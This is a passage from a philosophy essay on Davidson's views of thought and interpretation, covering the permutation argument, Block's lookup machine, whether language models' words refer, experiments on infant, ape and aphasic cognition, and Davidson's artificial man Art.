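This is a good reply to Davidson, who gave a reason why the computer with sensors couldn't mean dog and then moved quickly to the much larger conclusion that it would mean nothing at all. Kuczynski's cases are less helpful about computers, because a brain in a vat is still a human brain, and we already believe that human brains think. He leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. He also mostly doesn't answer Davidson's complaint about evidence. Even if a machine could think without any connection to its surroundings, an interrogator who saw only its answers might not know what it was thinking about.

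### What if every name referred to a shadow?

Suppose an interpreter can watch a speaker's surroundings as well as hear her words. The permutation argument says that she still can't settle what each word refers to. Take a language with the names "Ann" and "Bob" and the predicate "runs". Ann is running and Bob is standing still. Now reinterpret the language so that each name refers to the person's shadow, and "runs" is true of whatever is the shadow of something that runs. Then:

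"Ann runs" is true if and only if Ann's shadow is the shadow of something that runs, which is the case if and only if Ann runs.

"Bob runs" is true exactly when Bob's shadow is the shadow of something that runs, and so exactly when Bob runs.

The first sentence is still true and the second is still false. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, because those values depend only on the truth values of the parts. "Something runs" is now true if something is the shadow of a runner, and that happens exactly when something runs.

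The example assumes that everything has one shadow and shares it with nothing else. The general argument replaces shadows with a permutation, a function f that pairs each thing with exactly one thing and leaves nothing out. If a name N ordinarily refers to n, let it refer to f(n). Then reinterpret each predicate P so that

"N is P" is true if and only if there is some x such that f(x) = f(n) and x is P.

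Since f never maps two different things to the same value, the only such x is n. The condition therefore holds exactly when n is P.

The function can be as strange as we like. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, points out that the evidence would not rule out a theory on which "Aristotle" refers to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. Pointing doesn't settle what a word refers to either. If someone pokes a ball and says "that", a suitable permutation makes the word refer to the *Titanic*. The argument would work equally well for unspoken sentences stored in a brain or a computer.

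Davidson accepted the result and denied that there is any fact about what a name refers to beyond its role in a theory of when sentences are true. In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams reports Davidson's conclusion that there are no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than Sydney.

The evidence does exclude some theories, such as one on which "Ann" refers to Bob while "runs" keeps its usual meaning. The truth of "Ann runs" would then depend on what Bob was doing, and speakers would seem to make constant mistakes. The shadow reinterpretation, however, leaves the truth conditions of whole sentences unchanged. If contents are sets of possible worlds, someone who believes that Ann is running believes the same thing on either scheme, as long as everything has its own shadow in all the relevant worlds. If contents are structures of objects and properties, the two schemes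 give her different beliefs, one about Ann and running, the other about Ann's shadow and the property of being a runner's shadow. Sentences were supposed to reveal this structure, but they don't determine which of the two beliefs she has. They do still show that Lois treats "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differently, even if both names refer to the same shadow.

Davidson's own theory may not allow the argument. The interpreter needs the extra information that Ann has her own shadow to get from the condition about shadows to the one about Ann. Williams argues that the principle the argument needs would bring back the older problem of theories that connect "Schnee ist weiss" with green grass. The philosopher David Lewis accepted the formal construction but held that some interpretations are better because they use more natural objects and properties. His answer favors Ann over her shadow, but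 it relies on something besides the speaker's behavior.

### Same words, different inside

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagined a machine that types sensible answers without any intelligence. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They give those replies a definite personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.

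The machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can continue like this for an hour with a sensible reply to anything.

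Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could choose from just 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, its builders would have to prepare for 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needs the machine only as a counterexample to the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The machine would have this capacity without being intelligent, so whether behavior is intelligent must depend partly on what goes on inside whatever produces it.

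One objection is that the same reasoning would credit any machine's intelligence to its designers. Block replies that if engineers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its solutions would be its own. But if his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares this with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block also denies that intelligent beings must all work in the same way. He argues that if we met Martians who traded with us and contributed to our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

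Observing the machine in the open, as Davidson wanted, would not reveal that it only looks up its responses. Block argues that a robot's senses could supply only finitely many different inputs in a given time, so the programmers could list sequences of those as well. Davidson might object that the robot has no history of learning about dogs. If the table covered the robot's whole life, though, the robot would have met dogs and its later behavior would depend on those meetings, but only because the programmers had written one set of responses for a life with dogs and another for a life without them.

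Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and only part of it carries over to content. The stored sentences have their ordinary English meanings, since the programmers wrote them in English, but the machine has nothing that looks like a belief of its own. Suppose it types, in one conversation, that Bertha's sister lives in Ohio. A programmer could change that entry to Texas without affecting any other conversation, because no single state of the machine produces everything it types about the sister. If a person changed their mind about where she lives, many of their answers would change. So the same words can come from something with beliefs or something without them. It doesn't follow that two believers who differ internally must differ in what they believe, since Block's Martians could agree with us about everything.

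### Do a language model's words refer?

Language models do not work like Block's machine. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most can memorize only a small fraction of their training text and that they can handle text outside it. But a model trained only on text has had no contact with actual dogs or philosophers, so Davidson's question about what connects words with things applies to it.

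Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the connection between words and what they refer to in the people who wrote the text. They imagine that ants walking through sand leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. What Luke believes about Peano comes from the only sentence he has read about him, which was wrong, and is actually true of Gödel. Luke still refers to Peano because the name reached him through a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

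This view is called externalism about reference, and Kripke and Hilary Putnam are its best-known defenders. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because she uses it for whatever experts would call an elm.

If a model learns "Peano" from the sentence that Luke read, its word has the same history as his. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world does not prevent a model's words from referring. They think the important question, which they leave open, is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. A speaker may also need some intention to use a word as others do, but they warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about speech communities. Their last example is Izzy, who has been isolated from birth in a sensory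 deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy could learn to refer to Peano.

Davidson was concerned with the history of the thinker, not just of the word. He agreed that knowledge of dogs must have played a role somewhere in the computer's history, but he denied that this was enough for the computer to know anything about dogs. His view is compatible with Mandelkern and Linzen's, because they ask whether a model's words refer and set aside whether the model itself does. A library book contains the name "Peano", which refers to Peano, but the book has no beliefs about him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also treats inherited histories as an incomplete account, though they may explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses.

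The history of the name "Peano" would give us a reason to say that it refers to the man rather than his shadow, since people gave the name to the man. Externalists and Davidson do disagree on this point. As Williams explains, Davidson conceded that we could explain truth in terms of reference if we could first explain reference through causes or other facts that don't involve meaning. He doubted that anyone could explain reference this way.

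Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a word's history is not enough to give it meaning without the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural. The history of "bat" can't determine this because it includes both meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn from them.

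The conclusion depends on the claim that models lack the relevant intentions, which is partly a claim about their internal states. Suppose a model's activations when it produced "bat" differed depending on whether it was about to mention wings or cricket. This difference would help determine which meaning of "bat" applied, as Sita's intention does, but it would take more argument to show that it was an intention.

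### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard divides semantics into two parts. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, as "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things. He finds five positions on language models in the literature:

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
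| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure is similar to that of the world |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because the model's words come from people who used them to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only if the model has learned from human feedback |

Søgaard defends a sixth view, that a model's words get their reference from both internal structure and history. He thinks internal structure may matter more for colour words and history for proper names.

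Søgaard bases his case for internal structure on comparisons between models. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for English words are very different from those for German words, but the distances between points within each language form similar patterns. Researchers have used these patterns to match words across the two languages without a dictionary, and they have found similar matches between words and representations of images. Søgaard calls this "weak" referential semantics because it connects a model's words with other representations of the world, not with the world itself.

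According to an old objection, a match between two structures is trivial because we can pair up the members of any two groups of the same size. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance is fixed in advance, and most pairings would not preserve it. This also helps rule out some permutations. For example, a model's colour words should match pictures of coloured things better than pictures of their shadows, which are mostly grey. But a picture is a representation too, so someone who accepts the permutation argument can reinterpret the pictures along with the words.

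Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model that already works so well that training on feedback changes none of its numbers. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, but on this view its words refer and the original's do not. The same would be true of every copy of the two that people put online. Søgaard finds this absurd. But Davidson was willing to say that an exact copy of himself would have no thoughts, so externalists may also accept a difference between identical models.

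Søgaard finds history alone too generous as an account of understanding, because it would include a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He also describes two models that learned from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on a connection between "slams" and "door", and the other on a connection between "Benny" and "door". Only the first seems to have understood the sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, since Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke understands almost nothing about him. But it means that we can't learn what a model understands or believes from an account of how words get their reference.

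### Saying without believing

Even if we know what a sentence means, whoever produced it may not believe it. Block's programmers write Aunt Bertha's replies without believing they have lived her life. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears a remark about a bat and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker means. She later reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. Her words take their meaning from the earlier speaker, and she need not believe there is a bat of either kind.

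Davidson's radical interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, which may differ from the ones the speaker says. A person's tone of voice, the occasion and what the person does next usually show whether the words are meant. These signs are often missing with a language model. It learns from novels, quotations and arguments on both sides of a question, and a user can ask it to play someone who thinks the earth is flat. If the user then asks whether it really believes this, it may answer yes because the character would. The principle of charity is of little help here, because an interpreter who assumes that a speaker is sincere and consistent can find a whole set of beliefs in a well-played role, as readers do with characters in novels.

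She could compare the model's answers in many settings. If it still plans air routes for a round earth while playing the character, that is some evidence that the flat-earth belief is only part of the role. But its usual way of answering may be a role too, and more answers of the same kind won't settle whether it is. Researchers have also looked for mismatches between models' answers and their internal states.

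### Images, tools and bodies

Many current models take in images as well as text, so an interpreter can see more of what causes their answers than Turing's interrogator could. He can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and see whether the model's answer changes. Photographs may also provide some of the history that Davidson required when he wrote that a thought must be one that "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples", since a photograph of a dog traces back to a dog. But swapping the photographs doesn't show whether the model's answer is about the dog, the photograph or a pattern of pixels, which is the problem Davidson raised about the cow.

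Tools connect a model to the present state of the world. A model that can read a thermometer gets a different input when the room warms up, and if it can also control the heating, its actions affect later readings. An interpreter can then compare the model's statements with its actions. If it outputs "The room is too cold" but turns the heating down, she has reason to recheck either the statement or her interpretation of it.

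A robot could go further, learning "dog" from dogs while people watched and corrected it. This would come closest to meeting Davidson's demands for interaction with a shared world and a history of learning. He did not say how much of either was necessary, and he believed that thought comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child. But the permutation argument also applies to speakers who can point at things, and Block's robot has a body too. An interpreter would still have to examine how a robot produced its behavior to find out whether it was following a stored table.

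## Can a creature without speech have definite beliefs?

Davidson's argument about the oak left open whether a dog has beliefs that nobody can identify. His second argument would rule out such beliefs. He claimed that any creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs, that a creature with beliefs has the concept of belief, and that only a creature with a language can have that concept. If so, nothing without a language believes, wants or fears anything.

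Davidson used "the concept of belief" to mean the idea of a state that can be true or false. He thought that someone who believes it is raining must be capable of beliefs about beliefs, and must have some, though she need not be thinking about her belief that it is raining. Malcolm, by contrast, accepted that his dog had beliefs and denied only that it was aware of what it believed.

### Surprise

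Davidson supported the claim that belief requires the concept of belief with an example about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. A loud bang might have startled him whatever he believed, but the empty pocket can surprise him only if it contradicts something he believed. Davidson thought surprise required more than this, because the man might have believed the coin was there and then simply stopped believing it. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so form a belief about a belief, namely that his earlier one was false.

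Davidson then claimed that nobody could have the many beliefs that any single belief requires without sometimes being surprised in this way. The coin example shows only that surprise, as he described it, requires the concept of belief. A simpler creature might drop each belief when it met contrary evidence and never consider what it used to think. Davidson would say that such a creature had no beliefs to drop, but that is the point in dispute.

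Davidson also needed to show that the concept of belief requires language. In *Thought and Talk*, he argued that an interpreter needs to mention a speaker's beliefs only to make sense of the speaker's mistakes, and that we understand the idea of belief only through this use. He was more cautious in *Rational Animals*. He argued there that talking with others is enough to give a creature the idea of objective truth, but he admitted that he couldn't prove nothing else would: "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offered the analogy of the man bolted to the earth instead of a proof.

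Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), makes two objections to this analogy. First, two animals can respond to each other and to the same object without speaking, so the triangle seems to require joint action rather than language. Second, a creature must take its partner to be part of the outside world before the partner can help it form the idea of an outside world.

A story by the philosopher Donald Weiss illustrates the difficulty. Arthur, a creature from another planet, hatches alone on earth and grows up without a language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but fails. He tries again, paces about, and sits without moving for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected that Weiss's description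 assumed the answer, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then he has beliefs and thinks about them. To conclude that Arthur has no beliefs, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised, and the story's only support for that denial is that Arthur cannot talk.

### Roskies's objections

Roskies also considers the argument about the oak. In her reconstruction, beliefs have definite content, language has definite content, and therefore belief requires language. This is a fallacy, because the conclusion would follow only if nothing except language had definite content, and Roskies finds no argument for that. She is a little hard on Davidson, who did have a reason for singling out speech. He could think of no other behaviour that would show which of several possible beliefs the dog had. But that doesn't rule out such behaviour, or some other way for the content to be definite. Jerry Fodor,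 for example, held that thinkers have an inner language of thought, which an animal might have without being able to speak.

Her main objection is that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that each meaning makes one of Davidson's premises false or unsupported.

In the most demanding sense, having the concept of belief means understanding that other people can be mistaken about the world, and when they are likely to be. Psychologists usually test for this with a story in which someone puts an object away and it is moved while she is out. The child has to say where she will look for it. Children generally begin to pass at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and we readily credit them with beliefs. If they have beliefs but lack the concept, belief doesn't require the concept. Some researchers think that infants pass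 wordless versions of the test. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language.

In the least demanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks Davidson's use of surprise commits him to this sense. Infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, which she takes as evidence that they are surprised and so have the concept without having language.

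In an intermediate sense, having the concept of belief requires attributing mental states to others. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer to go for food that a dominant rival cannot see, which suggests that they keep track of what the rival sees. If this is enough, the concept again doesn't require language. Roskies agrees that there is no compelling evidence that any nonhuman animal attributes *beliefs*, but she replies that Davidson never explained why a believer would need to do so. She thinks his argument seems convincing because readers take the concept in a weak sense when he says that belief requires it, and in a strong sense when he says that it requires language.

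Roskies's case against the least demanding sense depends on counting a long look as surprise. Davidson would probably have called it something less than surprise. A satellite navigation system predicts where a car will be and corrects its map when a signal contradicts the prediction. It compares an expectation with new information and gives priority to the information, which is roughly how Roskies describes the infant. Few people would say that the system has the idea of having been wrong. So either the weak concept is so weak that a navigation system has it, or looking times alone don't show that infants have it. Davidson's view has a problem too, because he offered surprise as the mark of a believer but gave no way to distinguish it from a mere change of expectation except by asking the creature.

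### What did Davidson conclude about animals?

Because Davidson admitted the gaps in his argument, some readers doubt that he meant to deny animal thought. Couto (2019), in *(Re-)Interpretando "Thought & Talk"*, holds that he was a sceptic. On her reading, saying that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak is a fiction that helps us explain what the dog does. Without speech, we cannot show that it is literally true, or say whether the dog has thoughts at all.

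This is closer to what Davidson's arguments support than to what he believed. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, he wrote that "dogs do not have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes". But he saw no reason to treat creatures without thoughts or language worse than creatures with them.

### What the experiments can tell apart

Experiments on infants, apes and people who have lost much of their language are relevant to the whole dispute because they show how precisely nonverbal behaviour can distinguish one possible belief from another.

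Karen Wynn reported the best known of these studies in *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992). In her first experiment, 32 infants of about five months watched a small stage. Some saw a puppet, then a screen that hid it, and then a hand placing a second puppet behind the screen. When the screen dropped, there was either one puppet or two, and the infants looked longer when there was only one. Others saw a hand remove one puppet from a hidden pair, and they looked longer when two remained. In a later experiment, infants who had seen one puppet added to another looked longer at three than at two, so they were not merely expecting more than one.

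Some laboratories have repeated this result and others have failed to. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined 26 samples totaling 550 infants and found a reliable but modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

Wynn's result distinguishes expecting one puppet from expecting two, but it leaves open much else about what the infants expected. Simon, Hespos and Rochat (1995), in *Do Infants Understand Simple Arithmetic?*, repeated the experiment with dolls of the *Sesame Street* characters Elmo and Ernie, and sometimes secretly swapped one for the other. The infants looked longer at the wrong number of dolls but not at the wrong doll. They may not have been tracking number either. Feigenson, Carey and Spelke (2002), in *Infants' Discrimination of Number vs. Continuous Extent*, varied the size of the objects independently of their number, and found that infants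 responded to the total visible area instead of the number. An infant in Wynn's experiment may therefore have expected two puppets, two things, or a certain amount of stuff.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, adapted the false-belief test that children pass at age four. Their 56 infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In the crucial condition, the toy moved to the other box while she could not see. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach where she had left it. They therefore seem to distinguish where the toy is from where she will look for it. But they may expect this because they understand that she has a false belief, or simply because they expect people to reach for things where they last saw them.

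Later attempts to reproduce the infant findings have had mixed results. Results are worst for a related method that measures where viewers look when they anticipate someone's action. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four influential tasks of this kind with the original materials. Only one gave the original result, and it no longer did so when they removed confounding features. Roskies allowed for a weaker reading of the infant findings, noting that if the infants grasp only something like a forerunner of belief, their success is no evidence that the concept of belief can exist without language.

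Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used anticipatory looking in *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs*. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films in which a man in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a second man watched. The second man left, the costumed man moved to the other haystack and then ran away, and the second man returned with a stick. Neither haystack now hid anyone, so an ape that looked at the one where the second man had last seen his target was not just looking at where the target was. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked at that one first, an imbalance that chance would produce about one time in ten. In a second experiment with a hidden stone, 17 of 22 did so, a result much less likely to occur by chance.

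*Great Apes Use Self-Experience to Anticipate an Agent's Action in a False-Belief Test* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the apes had only learned a rule about where people go. Some apes first learned that a certain barrier was opaque, and others that a barrier that looked the same was see-through from close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque anticipated that he would search in the wrong place. A rule about visible movements would not explain this difference. The apes seem to have distinguished a man who could see the object from one who could not, but the test doesn't show whether they took him to have a belief or only to have missed something. Much the same team ran both studies, so independent replications would count for more.

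People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide another kind of evidence. In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men who could no longer reliably use grammar to tell sentences like "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" apart. The men could still subtract numbers in the right order and solve problems with nested brackets. In *Evidence for Cognition Without Grammar*, Varley and Siegal (2000) found that a man with similar damage could work out what someone would wrongly expect to find in a container. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) found intact reasoning about false beliefs in another patient. These are only a few individuals, but each shows that a person can have the ability tested without usable grammar.

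The men drew finer distinctions than the infants did, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ only in how the same parts are arranged. But written arithmetic is a system of public symbols, and the men had learned it while they could still speak. Davidson could accept this evidence, because he required a thinker to be able to communicate, not to put each thought into a sentence. These men had spent most of their lives talking and could still communicate by other means. The evidence refutes the view that we reason in the grammar of our native language, but Davidson did not hold that view.

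None of these results separates two descriptions of the same thing, which was what made Lois's beliefs and the dog's so hard to distinguish. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, suggest why. A creature could predict much of what others do by tracking a relation between a person, an object and a place, roughly where the person last encountered the object. This relation doesn't depend on how the object is described, so if Lois last encountered Superman on the roof, she last encountered Clark Kent there too.

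Low and Watts (2013) tested the idea with an object that was a different colour on each side, so an onlooker could mistake it for two objects. Adults could say what the onlooker would wrongly expect, but their eye movements showed no anticipation of the mistake. The doubts about looking tasks apply here too, but if the result is sound, the finer distinction appeared only in what people said.

### Are animal beliefs coarse?

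The simplest response is to accept the evidence and conclude that animals have real beliefs with coarse-grained content. On this view, the dog's belief doesn't distinguish that oak from the oldest tree in sight, just as Wynn's infants may have expected something that doesn't distinguish Elmo from Ernie. Our sentences are more precise than these beliefs, and we go wrong only when we treat every word of the "that" clause as part of what the animal believes.

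Davidson would answer that the ability to tell things apart is not yet thought. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he held that a mouse would have the concept of a cat only if it could understand what it would be to mistake something else for a cat. Suppose a mouse runs from a stuffed cat every day for a week and then stops. We can say that it has discovered its mistake or that its reaction has faded, and the coarse description fits both. A defender of coarse beliefs can reply that the mouse was mistaken whether or not it could think so, because its state had the function of indicating cats and occurred when there was no cat. This seems a reasonable account of false belief. Davidson's objection works only if a believer must also understand what falsehood is, so it depends on the argument from surprise, which has the gap already noted.

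### Could they be exact but inexpressible?

Jacob Beck argues in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013) that our failure to put an animal's thought into words doesn't show that the thought lacks definite content. He argues that the best explanation for the failure is probably that animals represent the world in a format that sentences cannot reproduce.

His main illustration is the sense of approximate number. A rat can learn to press a lever about eight times for food, and its errors grow in proportion to the number required. If, to simplify, it can tell two numbers apart only when the larger exceeds the smaller by at least 20 per cent, then it cannot tell eight from nine (a 12.5 per cent difference) or nine from ten (about 11 per cent), but it can tell eight from ten (25 per cent). "There were eight" is too exact a description of what the rat thinks after eight presses, because someone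 who believes that can distinguish eight from nine. "There were eight or nine" puts a sharp boundary after nine, where the rat has none. Yet the rat's state is not arbitrary, since a simple rule predicts which numbers it will confuse.

Davidson died in 2003, before Beck wrote, but *The Emergence of Thought* suggests a reply. He compared describing thoughts in sentences with describing objects in numbers. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any ten rising numbers would do as well, because only their order matters. Apatite is at 5 and diamond at 10, but it would be a mistake to ask whether diamond is twice as hard. Similarly, Davidson said, the more ways there are of matching our sentences to someone's language, the less that language can express. If several sentences describe the rat equally well, he could say that the extra precision belongs to our sentences, and that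 there is no exact thought they fail to capture.

This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a hidden sentence in the rat's head. It is less effective against Beck, because the rule about ratios describes the rat's state exactly, though not in a "that" clause. The remaining dispute is whether to call the state a belief. Davidson himself said that we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought, but nothing satisfactory for "half-formed minds", and he thought there might be a deep reason for this. Beck's example suggests that simple mathematics can describe at least some of these states.

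### Could they be maps?

Elisabeth Camp notes in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that maps, like sentences, have parts that combine in regular ways. Moving the marker for a well on a map changes its distance and direction from everything else at once, whereas a list of sentences would need many corrections. An animal that found its way with an inner map could plan a new route, and could be wrong about where things are. In *A Language of Baboon Thought?* (2009), Camp discusses baboons, which react more strongly to a recorded quarrel that seems to overturn the ranking of two families than to one that seems to overturn a ranking within a family. A branching diagram of families and their members would represent these rankings as well as sentences about who outranks whom.

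A map, like a set of names, can also represent one thing as two. Suppose a fox comes to one tree from the north by day and from the south by night, and its map has a separate marker for each approach. It buries food there by day. If it is hungry at night, it walks past the tree and takes the long way round to the northern side. The fox treats one tree as two, much as Lois treats one man as two. An observer could discover this from the fox's behaviour alone, so opacity, or something very like it, can show without speech. The observer still couldn't tell whether the fox thinks of a tree, a landmark or a place that smells of oak.

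Against Camp, Davidson could appeal to a scale of languages he described in the same essay. The simplest has only names and predicates. Adding "not", "and" and "or" gives a speaker endlessly many sentences, but an interpreter can still treat the basic ones as unbroken wholes. She has to find objects and properties within them only when the language also has "some" and "all". Davidson placed thought at this level because only there is there positive evidence that a speaker attributes properties to things. Ordinary maps are bad at expressing "some" and "all". A map can show a cat in the oak, but it has no obvious way to show that there is a cat in one of these trees, or that every cat climbs. Map-makers can add conventions for such things, but each one makes the map more like a language.

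The reply is persuasive about general thoughts, but it does little to show that an animal has no thoughts about a particular cat in a particular tree, which a map can easily represent. Davidson added that we need not be dogmatic about where thought begins. An observer who watched the fox for long enough could learn how many markers it has for the tree and what it does when one is wrong. But if two kinds of inner map would lead the fox along the same paths, she would have to look inside its head to find out which it uses.

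## Would complete knowledge of the inner workings reveal beliefs?

Davidson doubted that knowledge of a brain's workings could replace the interpreter's work, though looking inside the fox's head might show which map it uses. In "The Material Mind" (1973, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), he argued for this by imagining scientists who understand the physics of the brain completely and build an artificial man called Art from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art blinks, bleeds and answers questions as people do, and nobody could discover that he was artificial by watching him, talking to him or prodding him.

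When a pin pricks Art, he jumps and makes a sound like "Ouch!", and his makers can explain both in purely physical terms. Davidson accepted that each mental event in Art has a physical description, but denied that physics would supply a general description of all the events of one mental kind. In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), he illustrated the difference with a person counting sheep to fall asleep. A few goats are among the sheep, and the drowsy counter has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still number the animals and list the sheep as 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. The list is correct, but he can't use it to classify animal 13 or to state that goats have horns.

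Art's makers might hope to learn what he means by "whale" by finding out which sights and sounds cause him to say "That's a whale." But what he says also depends on his other beliefs. He might not say it if he learned that the creature was not a mammal, and he might say it of something that looked tiny if he thought he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. The makers can calculate the sounds he would produce in each case, but to learn what he means by "whale" they must also work out what he means by "mammal" and what he believes about telescopes, just as they would with a person. Having built him doesn't help them, because a circuit that engineers use to process information may not be processing any information for Art.

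Davidson conceded that the makers would have one advantage, which he considered unimportant. They could take Art apart and calculate what he would do, whereas an interpreter of a person has to run experiments. But this advantage is large, because they would know everything Art would do in any circumstances. The makers would still have to interpret that evidence, but they would have far more of it than the onlookers had about the dog under the oak.

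### Why are there no strict laws?

Some philosophers argued that physics can't describe a kind of action because people can perform it in endlessly many ways. For example, a man can greet a woman by bowing, winking or whistling. Davidson called this argument fatuous, since an object can also acquire a positive charge in endlessly many ways, and acquiring a charge is still a physical event.

Davidson's own argument, in "Mental Events" (1970), concerns the standards that govern each kind of description. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. A surveyor whose measurements broke this rule would suspect her tape or conclude that the rods had bent. She would keep the rule, because without it she could not assign lengths to anything. Davidson thought that rationality plays a similar part in assigning beliefs. If we are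 certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she seems to say that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her.

Physicists have norms too, such as a preference for simple theories. *Representation and Interpretation* replies that someone who studies thought must also find norms in the thing she studies. The principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a person reasonable, which an astronomer doesn't have to do with a black hole.

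A strict law linking a brain state to a belief would let physical evidence alone settle what someone believes. Davidson held that an attribution of belief must instead stay open to revision as we learn more about the person's other beliefs, desires and actions, so he concluded that no such law exists. He did not rule out a true generalisation linking the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates the difference with a room where every red object happens to be a ripe tomato or a ripe cherry. "Every red thing in the room is edible" is true, but it isn't a law, because a law would also have to cover hypothetical cases, and a green book in the room would not be edible if it were red.

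Davidson nevertheless believed that mental events are physical events. He held that they cause physical events, and that strict laws cover every cause and its effect. If no strict law mentions the mental, then a mental event that causes a movement must also have a physical description under which a strict law applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that earlier philosophers thought they would need to discover laws connecting mind and brain before they could identify the two, whereas Davidson used the absence of such laws to argue for the identity. On his view, Art's noticing the pin is an event in Art's body, but the concepts of physics don't classify it as noticing.

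Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith repeatedly offered laboratory subjects the same pairs of options, paying them only at the end. Some subjects chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. These circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions the subjects were almost perfectly consistent. When the experimenters counted the option a subject chose most often from each pair as her real preference, they found almost no circles from the start. Davidson took this to show how easily an interpreter can see behaviour as rational by dismissing awkward choices as slips. But the most frequent choices could have formed circles too, so the subjects' consistency was partly a discovery about them. This makes rationality look less like a condition the interpreter imposes.

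### What does the program leave out?

If Art ran on a computer program, his makers could read that as well. *Representation and Interpretation* argues they would learn only the syntax of its marks. A computer can tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 without knowing what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day. Its programmers could add those facts and the others they depend on. Davidson thought the machine might eventually have enough of them to count as having beliefs, but reading its program would still not reveal what any of its marks stood for.

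Davidson supported the distinction with a theorem of Tarski's. A sufficiently rich language can describe each of its own sentences, but it can't contain a predicate that applies to all and only the true ones. If it did, one could construct a sentence in it equivalent to "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Davidson offered this only as an analogy and said that he had no proof of the corresponding claim about minds. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, objects that the comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, because Tarski had an explicit theory of truth and Davidson had no comparable theory of psychology.

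The argument about syntax rules out only reading meanings from the program alone. Someone who knows the program may also know what the machine's sensors respond to, what trained it and what it does. Davidson wanted his interpreter to use evidence of this sort. The argument leaves open whether someone could read meanings from the program and this evidence together.

### Trusting a brain scanner

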